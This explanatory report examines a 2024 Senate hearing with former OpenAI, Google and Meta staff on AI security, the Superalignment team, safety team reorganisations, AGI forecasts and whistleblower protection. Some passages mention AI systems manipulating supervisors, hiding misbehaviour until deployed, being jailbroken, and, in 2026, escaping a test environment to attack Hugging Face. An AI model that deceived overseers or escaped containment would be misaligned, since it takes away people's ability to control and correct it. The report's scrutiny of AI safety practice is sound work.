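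He gave no dates, but GPT-4 existed for only about his last year and a half at OpenAI, so any flaw that exposed it while he was there must have existed at some point during that period. In May 2023, in the middle of that period, Altman assured the same subcommittee that OpenAI had strict security controls. Both men may have spoken honestly, since OpenAI could have fixed the flaws before Altman testified or found them only afterwards.

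Saunders's explanation was that one of OpenAI's goals was "maintaining research velocity", and that the company was reluctant to adopt security measures that would slow researchers down or give them more work. Under stricter controls, a researcher who wants to run an experiment may have to request permission, move to a separate machine or wait for a colleague to approve a file transfer. Safety researchers lose time too, because many of them need to look inside the models. It is easy for managers to keep postponing stricter controls, because they see these delays every day, while a theft may never happen.

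### What a thief would get

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it. The thief can also retrain it to remove its safety rules, and the developer cannot monitor or shut off the stolen copy. Theft therefore undoes the safeguards a company adds at release, and even a decision not to release the model.

Saunders put security first when Blumenthal asked him about preparing for more dangerous models. He said OpenAI would need to "nail security" so that nobody could steal such a system before the company had worked out what it could do. He later used the same point to answer the worry that regulation would help China. He said that if a foreign government stole an advanced system before anyone understood its dangers, the two countries could end up in a standoff, each afraid of what the other might do with it.

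Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told The New York Times in 2024 that if someone stole her company's latest technology, it would probably not be hugely harmful to society. The newspaper's article, which Malaysia's The Star republished as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), also cited studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others that had found AI was not significantly more dangerous than search engines.

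If that was right, GPT-4 was not very dangerous, and Saunders's claim mattered mainly as evidence of how OpenAI might protect a more dangerous model. Theft is a greater concern now because OpenAI rated Astra critical in September 2026, meaning it believes a thief could use the model to break into many well-protected systems.

### What outsiders know about OpenAI's security

OpenAI suffered a breach while Saunders worked there. Early in 2023, The Star reported, a hacker got into its internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff about the breach at a company meeting that April. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners, and they did not inform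 the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

Altman assured senators about OpenAI's security controls the following month, more than a year before the public learned of the breach. The hacker took conversations, not model weights, so the incident doesn't confirm Saunders's claim. But it shows that OpenAI was willing to keep a security failure from the public, which makes its public assurances less informative.

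After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager, sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024. He said the company told him the reason was that he had leaked other information, and he called the dismissal politically motivated. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that his security concerns had not led to his departure and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

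The memo is useful support for Saunders because Aschenbrenner raised the matter inside the company well before the hearing. But the two men were not entirely independent witnesses, since both worked on Superalignment and may have formed their views together.

OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, said in July 2024 that the company had started investing in security "years before ChatGPT". It had also recently created a Safety and Security Committee, whose members included Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency. Fortune (2024) reported that week that OpenAI had patched an app to encrypt users' conversations, which protects their privacy but does not affect who can copy a model.

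By 2026 the company also had to worry about models escaping on their own. That July, as Constantin reported, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. In November OpenAI announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would examine its models from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems as their subjects. The arrangements, which include a secure workspace on OpenAI's premises, discussions with employees and a procedure for settling disputes, give outsiders far more information than they had in 2024.

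The public evidence doesn't show which vulnerabilities Saunders meant in his sworn testimony, how long they lasted, when OpenAI fixed them or whether anyone used them. The answers would be in OpenAI's access logs and security tickets from 2021 to 2024. Even those might not show whether someone had copied a model, since a person who can get around access controls may also avoid leaving a record.

### What the Superalignment team was for

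OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist. It gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) explains why the company thought it needed new methods. Developers trained models to behave well largely by having people rate their answers and training them to produce highly rated ones, which works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Saunders made the same argument to senators, warning that future systems might find new ways to manipulate their supervisors or "hide misbehavior until deployed".

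The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on a huge scale. To get there, the researchers would use AI to help people judge work too difficult to check alone, and would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside a model. They would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether their methods detected the misalignment.

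The team intended to train models and run automated researchers, which would take a great deal of computing power, or "compute".

### The 20 per cent promise

OpenAI said it was dedicating 20 per cent of "the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. Less than a year later, about six people familiar with the team told Fortune that it had received nothing close to that. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team got a far smaller share through the company's quarterly budget, and that senior managers routinely rejected its requests for extra chips between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment.

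The team still produced some research, including experiments published in December 2023 in which a weaker model successfully controlled a stronger one. This was a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. One source told Kahn that the shortage of compute had kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

Five sources said the shortage grew worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Sutskever had voted for the removal and never returned to work, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. The boardroom feud could explain a shortage that began in November, but one that began in July would suggest that OpenAI never gave the promise much priority.

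Saunders's testimony that the team struggled for resources agrees with all this, but Kahn's sources were anonymous, and Saunders could have been one of them. According to Tech Brew's summary, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team got only about 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

How badly OpenAI broke its promise depends on what it had promised. One of Kahn's sources said that managers never told the team whether to expect 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or very little at first and most of it at the end. If the New Yorker's figure refers to the same stock of chips, the team got well under half its share even on the 5 per cent reading. Almost any early shortage would be consistent with the last schedule, but OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, before most of the chips would have been due.

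In the summer of 2024, senators asked OpenAI, in a letter on Senator Schatz's website, what steps it was taking to honour the promise or, if it was not honouring it, what percentage it was devoting to safety research. OpenAI replied that it had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company, "not just to a specific team", and that it was still keeping it. That passage of the reply gave no figure for what OpenAI had devoted to safety. Altman repeated the point on social media on 1 August, writing of "safety efforts across the entire company", according to NDTV.

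OpenAI is partly right about the wording. In its 2023 announcement, it called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. However, it also said the compute was for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and described work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as separate and additional. By 2024 the company was counting safety efforts of every kind, so it could meet the target by devoting more compute to ChatGPT's safety. OpenAI had changed the purpose of the promised compute as well as who would receive it.

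### Leike's resignation and the end of the team

Sutskever's departure became public in May 2024, and Leike announced his own two days later. Blumenthal read part of Leike's public statement to the witnesses. Leike had written that he and OpenAI's leaders had "finally reached a breaking point" over the company's priorities, and that it should put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generation of models. He listed security first among the neglected subjects. Kahn quoted other posts in which Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind".

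Blumenthal asked the witnesses whether, from their own experience, they agreed with Leike. Saunders, who had worked under Leike, agreed and took him to mean that OpenAI was not ready for models that could help novices make biological weapons or carry out new kinds of cyberattack. He pointed out that people could still jailbreak every existing system, or talk it out of its safety rules. OpenAI would need a way to prevent this before it sold a model that was useful to millions of people but could also help a few of them build a weapon. Mitchell also agreed with Leike, but she had never worked at OpenAI and spoke about technology companies in general.

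OpenAI told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the group and moving them to other jobs in the company. Bloomberg reported that their work would become part of OpenAI's broader research, according to Goldman (2024). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said the company had to keep raising the standard of its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They wanted rigorous testing, "world-class security" and a tight feedback loop, with less emphasis on theories about models that did not yet exist.

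There is a good reason for that choice: researchers learn a lot from testing a working model, and methods they devise for one that doesn't exist yet may turn out to be useless. But the plan works only if each new model is a small enough step that testers discover problems while they can still contain them. The Superalignment team existed in case a step was too large for that. Saunders told senators that even with the team in place, researchers had to figure things out as they went along, which he called "a terrifying prospect when catastrophic harm is possible".

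Many of the people who might have continued the work left. Fortune (2024) listed eight further departures in August, including the co-founder John Schulman, who joined Leike at Anthropic. By then, around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left, Fortune (2024) reported in October. Some of them continued safety research elsewhere, so the field kept part of the work that OpenAI lost.

### Safety teams since 2024

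OpenAI continued to employ and reorganise safety researchers. In July 2026 its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whom the company had made vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, noted that this was the second such merger in less than two years.

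A few weeks later, a dispute began over whether OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team. OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree on that point but agree on the new arrangement, which Constantin describes. Separate senior researchers are responsible for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, and OpenAI said they all report to Jain. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin objected that no single team now sees all the risks together, although Jain presumably does.

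Merging safety and model-building teams can help safety staff. Researchers who sit with the people building a model hear about problems earlier, and a vice president in charge of both groups can give safety researchers the chips that Superalignment lacked. The danger is that the same executive is also under pressure to deliver the next model. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra two months after the July merger, so the new structure did not stop test results from reaching people willing to act on them.

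David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned around the same time. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, and wanted AI developers to be as rigorous as nuclear plants. OpenAI said that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson's complaint is similar to Leike's, but he made it after two more years of experience and many more launches.

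### When did the witnesses expect AGI?

The amount of preparation needed depends on how soon dangerous systems arrive, and the witnesses disagreed about that. Saunders wrote that it was "plausible that an AGI system could be built in as little as three years". He defined AGI as OpenAI's charter does, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

At the end of the hearing, Blumenthal invited predictions of when AI would be as smart as people. Saunders instead said that when he had thought about it, he had put the odds at one in ten or higher that a system which "could be catastrophically dangerous" would arrive within roughly three years. He added that it would probably take longer, perhaps five or ten years.

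Toner said many people inside the top AI companies thought they might reach AGI in "10 or 20 years", while some believed it could be "as close as one to three years away". Many of the same people thought that success could, at worst, lead to "literal human extinction". She gave no timeline of her own and told senators she did not know how long they had to prepare. Blumenthal had cited only the shorter estimate in his opening remarks, calling one to three years "the latest prediction".

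Employees of these companies see models before the public does, which gives their estimates some weight. But they have also chosen careers in the technology, and many own shares whose value depends on rapid progress. Toner's range is good evidence of what insiders believed in 2024, but much weaker evidence of when AGI would arrive.

Mitchell doubted that the question made sense. She said she did not know "what it means for an AI system to have human level intelligence". People can compare a system with humans on particular tasks, but she thought it was a mistake to add the tasks together and call the result basically human. She suggested that pursuing AGI "might be inherently problematic" and that developers should build models for specific jobs, which they could test and control far more thoroughly.

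Her objection works well against vague talk of machines as smart as people. It is weaker against the charter's definition, which is at least about tasks, though someone would still have to decide which tasks count and what "most" means. It barely applies to Saunders's 10 per cent estimate, because a system can be catastrophically dangerous through a single capability without resembling a human mind.

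Harris thought the date might not matter much to Congress. At conferences, he had found that researchers who feared AI could wipe out humanity wanted almost the same laws as he did, including licensing and liability. Blumenthal agreed with him.

### The olympiad gold medal

To show how quickly AI was improving, Saunders cited an international computer science competition he had spent years training for in high school. He said OpenAI's new o1 system had gone from failing to qualify to "winning a gold medal", doing better than he had.

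OpenAI's published results are less impressive. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes a version of o1 with extra training in programming that scored 213 points on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which put it in the 49th percentile. Like the human contestants, it had ten hours for six problems and could submit 50 answers to each. It used a method for choosing which answers to submit, and would have averaged 156 points if it had chosen the 50 at random.

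The system passed the gold medal threshold, with 362 points, only when OpenAI let it submit 10,000 answers per problem, 200 times the limit. This shows that the model could produce a good answer among thousands of attempts, with the contest's scoring system to identify it. At work, programmers rarely have a perfect judge to check so many attempts. Saunders left out the larger submission allowance in both his written and oral testimony, so a senator would reasonably have believed that the system had won under the normal rules.

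Although Saunders was wrong about what o1 had done, he was right about how fast the technology was moving. At the 2025 olympiad, OpenAI's system achieved a gold-level score with the same time limit and 50-submission cap as the human contestants, The Decoder reported. The company had not trained a model specifically for the contest. It used several general-purpose reasoning models, the best of which had recently reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

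### The forecasts in late 2026

Three years from the hearing is September 2027. Saunders may have meant a slightly earlier date for the 10 per cent estimate, because he was describing what he thought when he decided to leave OpenAI, about seven months before he testified.

Part of what Saunders feared has arrived early. At the hearing he gave "unprecedented kinds of cyber attacks" as an example of what the next dangerous models might do, and less than two years later OpenAI gave Astra its highest risk rating for cyberattacks. He had warned of something that *could* be catastrophically dangerous, and Astra meets that description by OpenAI's own standards. One outcome can't prove that his 10 per cent estimate was correct, but it makes it hard to call him an alarmist for giving a figure that low.

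His AGI forecast is still unresolved. A system's ability to win programming medals and break into computers does not mean it outperforms people at most economically valuable work, which includes many jobs unlike a contest. Two years on, though, progress looks closer to the aggressive predictions that worried Toner than to the 10 or 20 years that many of her contacts expected.

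## What did the former Google and Meta employees say about safety work inside those companies?

Mitchell and Harris testified that the people Google and Meta employed to prevent harm had little influence over what the companies built, and that doing this work well didn't help their careers much. They said little about when AGI might arrive. Harris was right that both of his old teams at Meta no longer existed, although Meta moved most of their members elsewhere in the company. The career argument is plausible, but neither witness offered figures to support it.

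### Mitchell's four gaps

Mitchell began to worry about training data in 2015, after she gave an AI system a set of photos of an oil depot explosion that had wounded dozens of people. The system commented on how great it was, which Mitchell attributed to the cheerful tone of its training data. Like many of her colleagues, she had been gathering whatever data she could find on the web.

This episode illustrates the first of four industry gaps listed in her written testimony, which is that developers lack a mature science of how training data shapes a model's output. She told Senator Padilla that a baker knows what an extra egg does to a cake, while AI developers have no such recipes. She proposed controlled experiments, called ablation studies, in which researchers alter the training data, see how the model's behaviour changes, and repeat the test as they make the model larger. She said that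 developers of large language models had all but forgotten these studies because they cared more about the quantity of data than its quality.

Mitchell thought such experiments would help with both present harms and feared catastrophes. She wrote that a model is most likely to activate weapons and lie about it when its training data contains something similar. Saunders raised the danger of a system that learns to fool its supervisors. Checking the data might not catch this, because a system could learn to do it without having seen any examples of deceit. Mitchell acknowledged that researchers disagree about whether models can produce things unlike anything in their training data.

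Mitchell wanted developers to report results separately for each group, because an overall figure can hide differences between groups. For example, a system that finds 90 of 100 cancers could find 58 of 60 in men but only 32 of 40 in women, missing one in five of the women's cancers. She also wanted developers to choose a measure that suits the task. For cancer, the share of real cases found may matter more than the number of false alarms. She asked senators not to write the word "accuracy" into law, because it refers to one particular measure and often the wrong one. Finally, she wanted developers to measure their training data as carefully as their models.

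Mitchell used "foresight" to mean working out, before building a system, who might use it and whom it might affect. She gave senators a chart for doing this. One side lists the people, intended and unintended, including malicious users and people who appear in the training data. The other lists the situations in which someone might use the system, including ones its developers never planned for. Developers fill in every box, and may decide from the answers not to build the system. Mitchell thought companies that say they "cannot predict" how AI will behave, and so must release it to find out, were often just bad at this exercise.

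To close the remaining gap, transparency, Mitchell proposed that developers keep records at four stages: data preparation, training, evaluation and release. Companies could show sensitive records to approved outsiders under a confidentiality agreement, so competitors would not learn trade secrets. She asked Congress for grants to fund the new research needed to close the gaps in data science and measurement. Companies could start on foresight and record-keeping immediately, and she wanted the law to require them to do so.

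### Why Mitchell made ethics something to launch

Mitchell is best known for the model card, a short document that a developer publishes with a model. The card describes what the model is for and where it works badly, and compares its performance across groups, such as people of different races, genders or ages.

Mitchell designed the model card to suit Google's incentives. Promotions and raises there pushed staff to launch things, and she had found it hard to interest developers in thinking ahead. A team could launch a model card, so a developer who spent time on one had finished work to show. Mitchell also expected that writing the card would change the model. Listing the ways people might use a system makes a developer think about them, and a developer who has to report results for women and men separately may fix a difference before publishing it.

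This second effect depends on timing. A team that starts the card early can act on what it finds, but once managers have settled the design and the launch date, the card can only describe the result. Mitchell took the company's preference for launches as given when designing the card, and developers could like it even if the people who filled it in had no influence over the product.

### Who was in the room

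Mitchell told Blumenthal that technology companies find responsible-AI teams useful because it lets them tell senators they have such teams. She said these teams are "usually left out of the room" when a company makes critical decisions about how to develop its technology. She did not name a specific company or decision.

Harris had appended an article describing what this could look like at Google, although the events took place nearly two years after Mitchell left. According to the New York Times, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, decided within days of ChatGPT's release to prepare a range of AI products immediately. Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer, then told a council of executives that Google would fast-track approvals, in what he called a "green lane" approach. The presentation included a question about what the company was missing "in order to fast-track approvals".

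Jen Gennai, Google's director of responsible innovation, was at the meeting, and the newspaper relied on her recollection of it. Walker asked those present for their concerns, and a cloud executive insisted on a full review. The group eventually agreed to limit the rollout and call the chatbot an experiment. A Google spokeswoman said the council could not decide how the company released products. The person responsible for safety was therefore in the room and may have helped secure some limits, but Pichai had already made the main decision. Mitchell's phrase is too strong for this case, though the case supports her point about influence.

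### Mitchell's departure from Google

In her written testimony, Mitchell thanks Google executives for their "kindness and support" in letting her start the Ethical AI team, and does not mention that the company fired her. The dispute began with her co-lead, Timnit Gebru, who left in December 2020. Bloomberg News' *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021) reports that Gebru said Google fired her for refusing either to retract a paper critical of an important Google technology or to remove the names of its Google authors. Google said she had resigned. Mitchell co-wrote the paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, and cites it in her testimony as an example of the due diligence that companies should do on language models.

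Mitchell then used automated software to search company email for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru, according to *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (Kahn, 2021). Google locked Mitchell out of its systems for five weeks and dismissed her on 19 February 2021. It said a review had found several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the "exfiltration of confidential business-sensitive documents" and of other employees' private data (Axios, *Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021).

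Mitchell said Google was punishing her for speaking up. She wrote at the time that Gebru's firing had traumatised the team and that "we are being increasingly punished for that trauma". ZDNet's *Google fires top ethical AI expert Margaret Mitchell* reports that she said she had raised concerns about race and gender and objected to Google's treatment of Gebru. Her union was also concerned that Google was retaliating.

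The two versions are compatible on the facts. Mitchell did search the email, and a company can enforce a genuine rule because it wants to get rid of a critic. Outsiders can't tell whether Google would have dismissed a less troublesome employee for the same search. The dismissal gave Mitchell a reason to resent Google, but at the hearing she did not use it against the company and criticized the industry in general.

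In the same week, Google put several AI ethics teams under one executive, Marian Croak. Kahn expected the firing and the reorganisation to increase doubts about the company's commitment to ethical AI.

### Meta's two teams

Harris told senators that the Civic Integrity and Responsible AI teams no longer existed. Civic Integrity handled Facebook's role in elections around the world. After the 2020 US election, Facebook dispersed the team's roughly 300 members within a larger group, Central Integrity, run by vice president Guy Rosen, according to The Information's *Facebook Splits Up Unit At Center of Contested Election Decisions*.

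Meta disputes that it "dissolved" its Civic Integrity team. Monika Bickert, its head of content policy, said in a television interview transcribed by Media Matters that the company had built a bigger team and that Civic Integrity had become part of it. Rosen (2021) wrote in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* that more than 40,000 people worked on safety and security, up from 35,000. He did not mention the break-up of Civic Integrity.

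Both sides could be right, because a company can employ more safety staff overall while fewer of them focus on a particular problem. Editor & Publisher's *As midterms loom, elections are no longer top priority for Meta CEO* reports that Meta's core election team of more than 300 people had dispersed by the 2022 midterms. About 60 people still worked mainly on elections, while others split their time between elections and other projects.

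Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most of the members moved to the group building generative AI products and some to AI infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team To Focus More On Generative AI*. A spokesman, Jon Carvill, said the members would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. Meta said the new structure would help it scale up to meet future needs, according to Maginative's *Meta Disbands Responsible AI Team*, which also notes that several of the team's leaders had already left. Fortune (2022) reported that Meta had also disbanded a third group, Responsible Innovation, which examined possible ethical problems with its products.

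The moves put Meta's specialists closer to developers but under managers whose main job is to ship products. OpenAI's merger of its safety and research teams involved much the same trade-off. Meta has explained where the specialists went, but not who took over their teams' authority to object, if they had any.

### Staff cuts and the bear

Harris also said that trust and safety teams, which deal with abuse and harmful content, had "shrunk dramatically" across the industry. When Blumenthal asked whether this was true of every company, Harris referred him to an appended report, *Big Tech Backslide*, by the campaign group Free Press. According to Free Press (2023), Meta, Twitter and YouTube had removed 17 policies against hate and disinformation and laid off more than 40,000 employees and contractors between them.

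The layoff figure covers jobs of every kind. In its announcement of the report, Free Press says that "many" of the lost jobs were on trust and safety teams but gives no number. The report is about social media platforms, so it provides little evidence of how carefully the same companies tested AI models. Harris named TikTok as an exception, saying it had hired many of the people its competitors let go.

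He explained the decline with a story he said people told inside at least two of the biggest technology companies. In the story, the companies are running from a bear, which represents senators and regulators. The bear eats the slowest runner, so each company only has to be faster than one other. By this reasoning, a company is spending the right amount on trust and safety as long as it can point to a competitor doing a worse job.

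In Hendrix's transcript, Harris concludes that a company should avoid being "the second slowest", but he presumably meant the slowest. Harris did not say at which companies people told the story, or whether managers used it to set budgets or only as a joke.

If companies think the way the bear story describes, they will all stay a little ahead of the worst one, and when the worst one cuts its safety staff, the others can cut theirs too. After Twitter's huge layoffs under Elon Musk, companies that made smaller cuts could say they still compared well. The timing of the layoffs fits this explanation, but companies were also cutting costs in every area, which can be explained without the bear story.

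A regulator could penalise every company below a fixed standard, however many there were, so that being slightly better than the worst would no longer protect a company. This is the best argument in Harris's testimony for binding rules, and it holds even if nobody at the companies has bad intentions.

His other example shows the pressure on a company that tries to do better. In 2018 Facebook chose to show people fewer viral videos and more posts from friends and family. Harris said that this gave TikTok an opening, and that Facebook and Instagram were now competing for those viewers with similar videos. TikTok might have grown quickly anyway, but a manager at Meta could easily have concluded that a company that shows restraint loses viewers to its competitors.

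### What a performance review leaves out

Harris and Mitchell both told Blumenthal that careers in safety suffer because nobody sees the harms that safety work prevents. When employees have to show their managers what they have achieved, a developer can point to a product and its number of users, while someone who persuaded a team to drop a risky feature has to argue that it would have caused trouble. As Mitchell wrote, "you're not promoted for the bad headlines that never exist". Harris had heard of companies asking staff to show that their work had reduced the number of public relations emergencies, which he thought impossible.

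Safety staff are therefore promoted more slowly. Mitchell said that they tend to remain at lower levels, where they can't do much to change the company. Most of the people who reach the top will have got there by launching products, and they decide what the next round of reviews should reward. New employees notice this, as did the acquaintance at Facebook who told Harris that he or she never joined such teams.

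Mitchell acted on this belief years before she testified to the Senate, by turning her ethical work into something that could be launched, so she probably didn't adopt it for the hearing. But an explanation this neat can spread through an industry whether or not it is true.

Safety teams do produce numbers that an employee could put in a performance review. Rosen reported that Facebook had removed more than 265,000 pieces of content for breaking its rules on voter interference, and had banned over 890 militarised groups. But these figures measure effort, and they could rise because the problem was getting worse. They also wouldn't help an employee who redesigned a product so that there was less to remove. The incentive that Harris and Mitchell described probably affects early, preventive work, which Mitchell most wanted, more than it affects enforcement.

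There is little independent evidence that safety staff are passed over for promotion. In 2025 Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* cited an academic paper that found layoffs had made careers in the field more precarious. That gives ambitious people another reason to avoid the field, but it doesn't show that safety staff are passed over. Google and Meta could test the claim by using their personnel records to compare how long safety staff and product developers at the same level wait for promotion. Neither witness had such figures to give the subcommittee.

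### The dispute over Stable Diffusion 1.5

Harris's complaint about Mitchell's employer, Hugging Face, concerned Stable Diffusion 1.5, a free program that makes images from written descriptions.

Developers had trained it with LAION-5B, an index of images and captions from the web. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 3,200 suspected images of child sexual abuse in the index, according to Fortune (2023). Hendrix (2023), an interview with David Thiel, who wrote the Observatory's report, puts the number of verified images at more than 1,000. Blumenthal told the hearing that training datasets were "filled with thousands of known images". This overstates the finding, because most of the thousands were only suspected and the index covered billions of pictures.

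Fortune reported that before the discovery, anti-abuse researchers thought these programs produced abusive images only by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from innocent photographs of children. The finding supports Mitchell's argument that developers should know what is in their data. But the programs may also combine material in the way researchers first thought, in which case removing the illegal images would not be enough to make a model safe.

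Shortly before the hearing, Harris had helped write IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). People had downloaded the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face more than six million times in a month. Asked why the company still hosted it, a spokeswoman said that Hugging Face did not tolerate such material and encouraged people to use a safer version. After this reply, the original was no longer on the site. Hugging Face said it had not taken the program down and suggested asking Runway, the company that created it, but Runway did not reply.

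At the hearing, Harris said that Runway had removed its copy, but that Hugging Face had "chosen not to take down other versions". Users had since uploaded dozens more. Harris, who had worked in content moderation, saw no excuse for letting users upload files under the name of a program that researchers had linked to abuse images. He made the same charge against Civitai, another hosting site. Civitai had told him and his co-authors that it did not know what data had gone into the program and would remove it only with evidence of misuse.

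Harris also said he believed that Hugging Face had signed child safety principles organised by the charity Thorn. His own article names seven of the ten original signatories, but not Hugging Face, so he may have been mistaken.

Mitchell, who had not known about the other copies, described how hard it is to find such material. Possessing it is a crime, so a researcher who finds it in a dataset may be breaking the law. "You have to try and see if it's there," she said, "but you can't really see if it's there." Automatic filters could also remove legitimate material. She asked for the government's help and suggested it might work with Common Crawl, an organisation that collects much of the web data used in AI, to check the data before anyone trains a model on it.

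The Stanford researchers got around the obstacle by working with the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and other anti-abuse charities, and they reported the original links to the police. Digital fingerprinting, which Harris described earlier in the hearing, also helps. A computer converts each picture to a code and compares it with the codes of known abuse images, so nobody has to look at the pictures. This works only for images that the authorities have already recorded.

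Mitchell was right about the law, but Harris had complained about something else. Stanford had already done the search, and Hugging Face could find files named Stable Diffusion 1.5 without further investigation. A better defence would have been that removal achieves little once millions of people have a model. Harris conceded that nobody can recall such a model, but argued that a host can still make it harder to find. His argument was stronger, since the remaining copies were on public websites with staff who could delete them.

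Just before the Stanford report came out, LAION announced that it was temporarily taking its datasets offline. Stability AI, which had paid for the computing power to train version 1.5, said it used filtered data for later models. Neither step affected the copies already in circulation.

### Staffing and model cards after the hearing

The cuts that Harris described continued. Platformer reported in 2025 that successive layoffs had reached Meta, Google and Microsoft, and that the platforms had rolled back policies as their safety workforces shrank. It concluded that the industry's investment in content moderation had peaked some years earlier. Its reporting covers moderation much better than the smaller teams that examine AI models. By then, Meta had spread the members of its teams doing that work across its product groups.

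Mitchell's model cards have lasted better than either of Harris's teams. They were already common across the industry when Blumenthal introduced her, and Google still publishes them for its Gemini models. Mitchell had wanted developers to write the card while they could still change the model, but in March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, available to the public about three weeks before publishing its card.

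## Why did the witnesses say the law did not protect employees who speak out?

American whistleblower law mostly protects people who report lawbreaking, but the witnesses told senators that much of what worried them was legal. An employee who warned the government about a dangerous launch could therefore lose their job and have no clear remedy. That was a fair description of the law in September 2024. California has since closed part of the gap, and a federal bill would close more of it if Congress passed it. It is unclear whether either would have helped the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026.

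### A danger that breaks no law

In an exchange transcribed in Whistleblower Network News' *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2024), Toner said that because so few rules apply to technology companies, "many of these concerning practices are not illegal". She said this leaves employees unsure whether existing protections cover them. For example, they have to guess whether a concern is "enough of a financial issue" to fall under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets.

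The gap exists because Congress has protected whistleblowers one sector at a time. It covered nuclear workers in 1978, federal employees in 1989 and airline staff later, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, but it has passed no such law for AI. One federal law does protect people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only if they work for the government, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Most state laws, apart from New York's, cover only reports of lawbreaking. Staff at listed companies may also be able to use the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law against corporate fraud, but their report has to involve fraud or a breach of the SEC's rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems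 as Technology Grows*.

Suppose that in 2024 an engineer at a privately owned AI company in California learns that managers skipped a test of whether a new model can help people make biological weapons. The company has promised the White House that it will test its models, and its own written policy requires this test. The engineer tells a federal agency, and the company fires her.

She isn't a government employee, so the federal law on public dangers doesn't cover her. Sarbanes-Oxley is little use to her because the company has no public shareholders. California protects workers who report a breach of law, but no law required the test. A good lawyer might still win her protection, perhaps by arguing that the company had deceived its private investors about its testing. But she would have had to decide whether to speak before knowing if a court would accept that argument.

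Saunders wanted the law to protect employees who report a suspected "harm or risk imposed on society", even if no one has broken a law. Blumenthal agreed that failing to build safety features into a product may be unethical and harmful without being illegal, so a strict reading of whistleblower law might not protect employees who report it.

A company could object that risk is much harder to judge than illegality. A court can decide whether a company broke a statute, but experts disagree about how dangerous an AI model is, as the four witnesses did about AGI. An employee might disclose trade secrets because of a danger that doesn't exist. But judges have applied the phrase "substantial and specific danger" to federal employees for about three decades, and it rules out vague unease. Lawmakers can also limit who may receive a report, so that an employee can tell a regulator about a secret without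 revealing it to a competitor.

### Nobody to call

Mitchell said she had taught herself when a disclosure counts as whistleblowing and when it merely breaks a confidentiality agreement, because Google and the rest of the industry gave staff no information about it. She wanted an agency that employees could phone with hypothetical questions. Without one, she said, "it's you and you alone" against a rich company whose lawyers can punish the smallest mistake. She also suggested that companies explain whistleblowing to new staff during orientation.

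Saunders said it was unclear which parts of government had expertise in which problems. Employees want to talk to someone who understands the issue and can do something about it. Better legal protection would not solve this. An engineer who reported a missing test could win her case against the company and still have sent her report to an office where nobody knew what the test was for.

### OpenAI's exit agreement

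Saunders also told senators how OpenAI had discouraged people from speaking after they left. Departing employees risked losing their equity, or ownership stake, if they would not promise to stop criticising the company, and the exit agreement forbade them to reveal that it existed.

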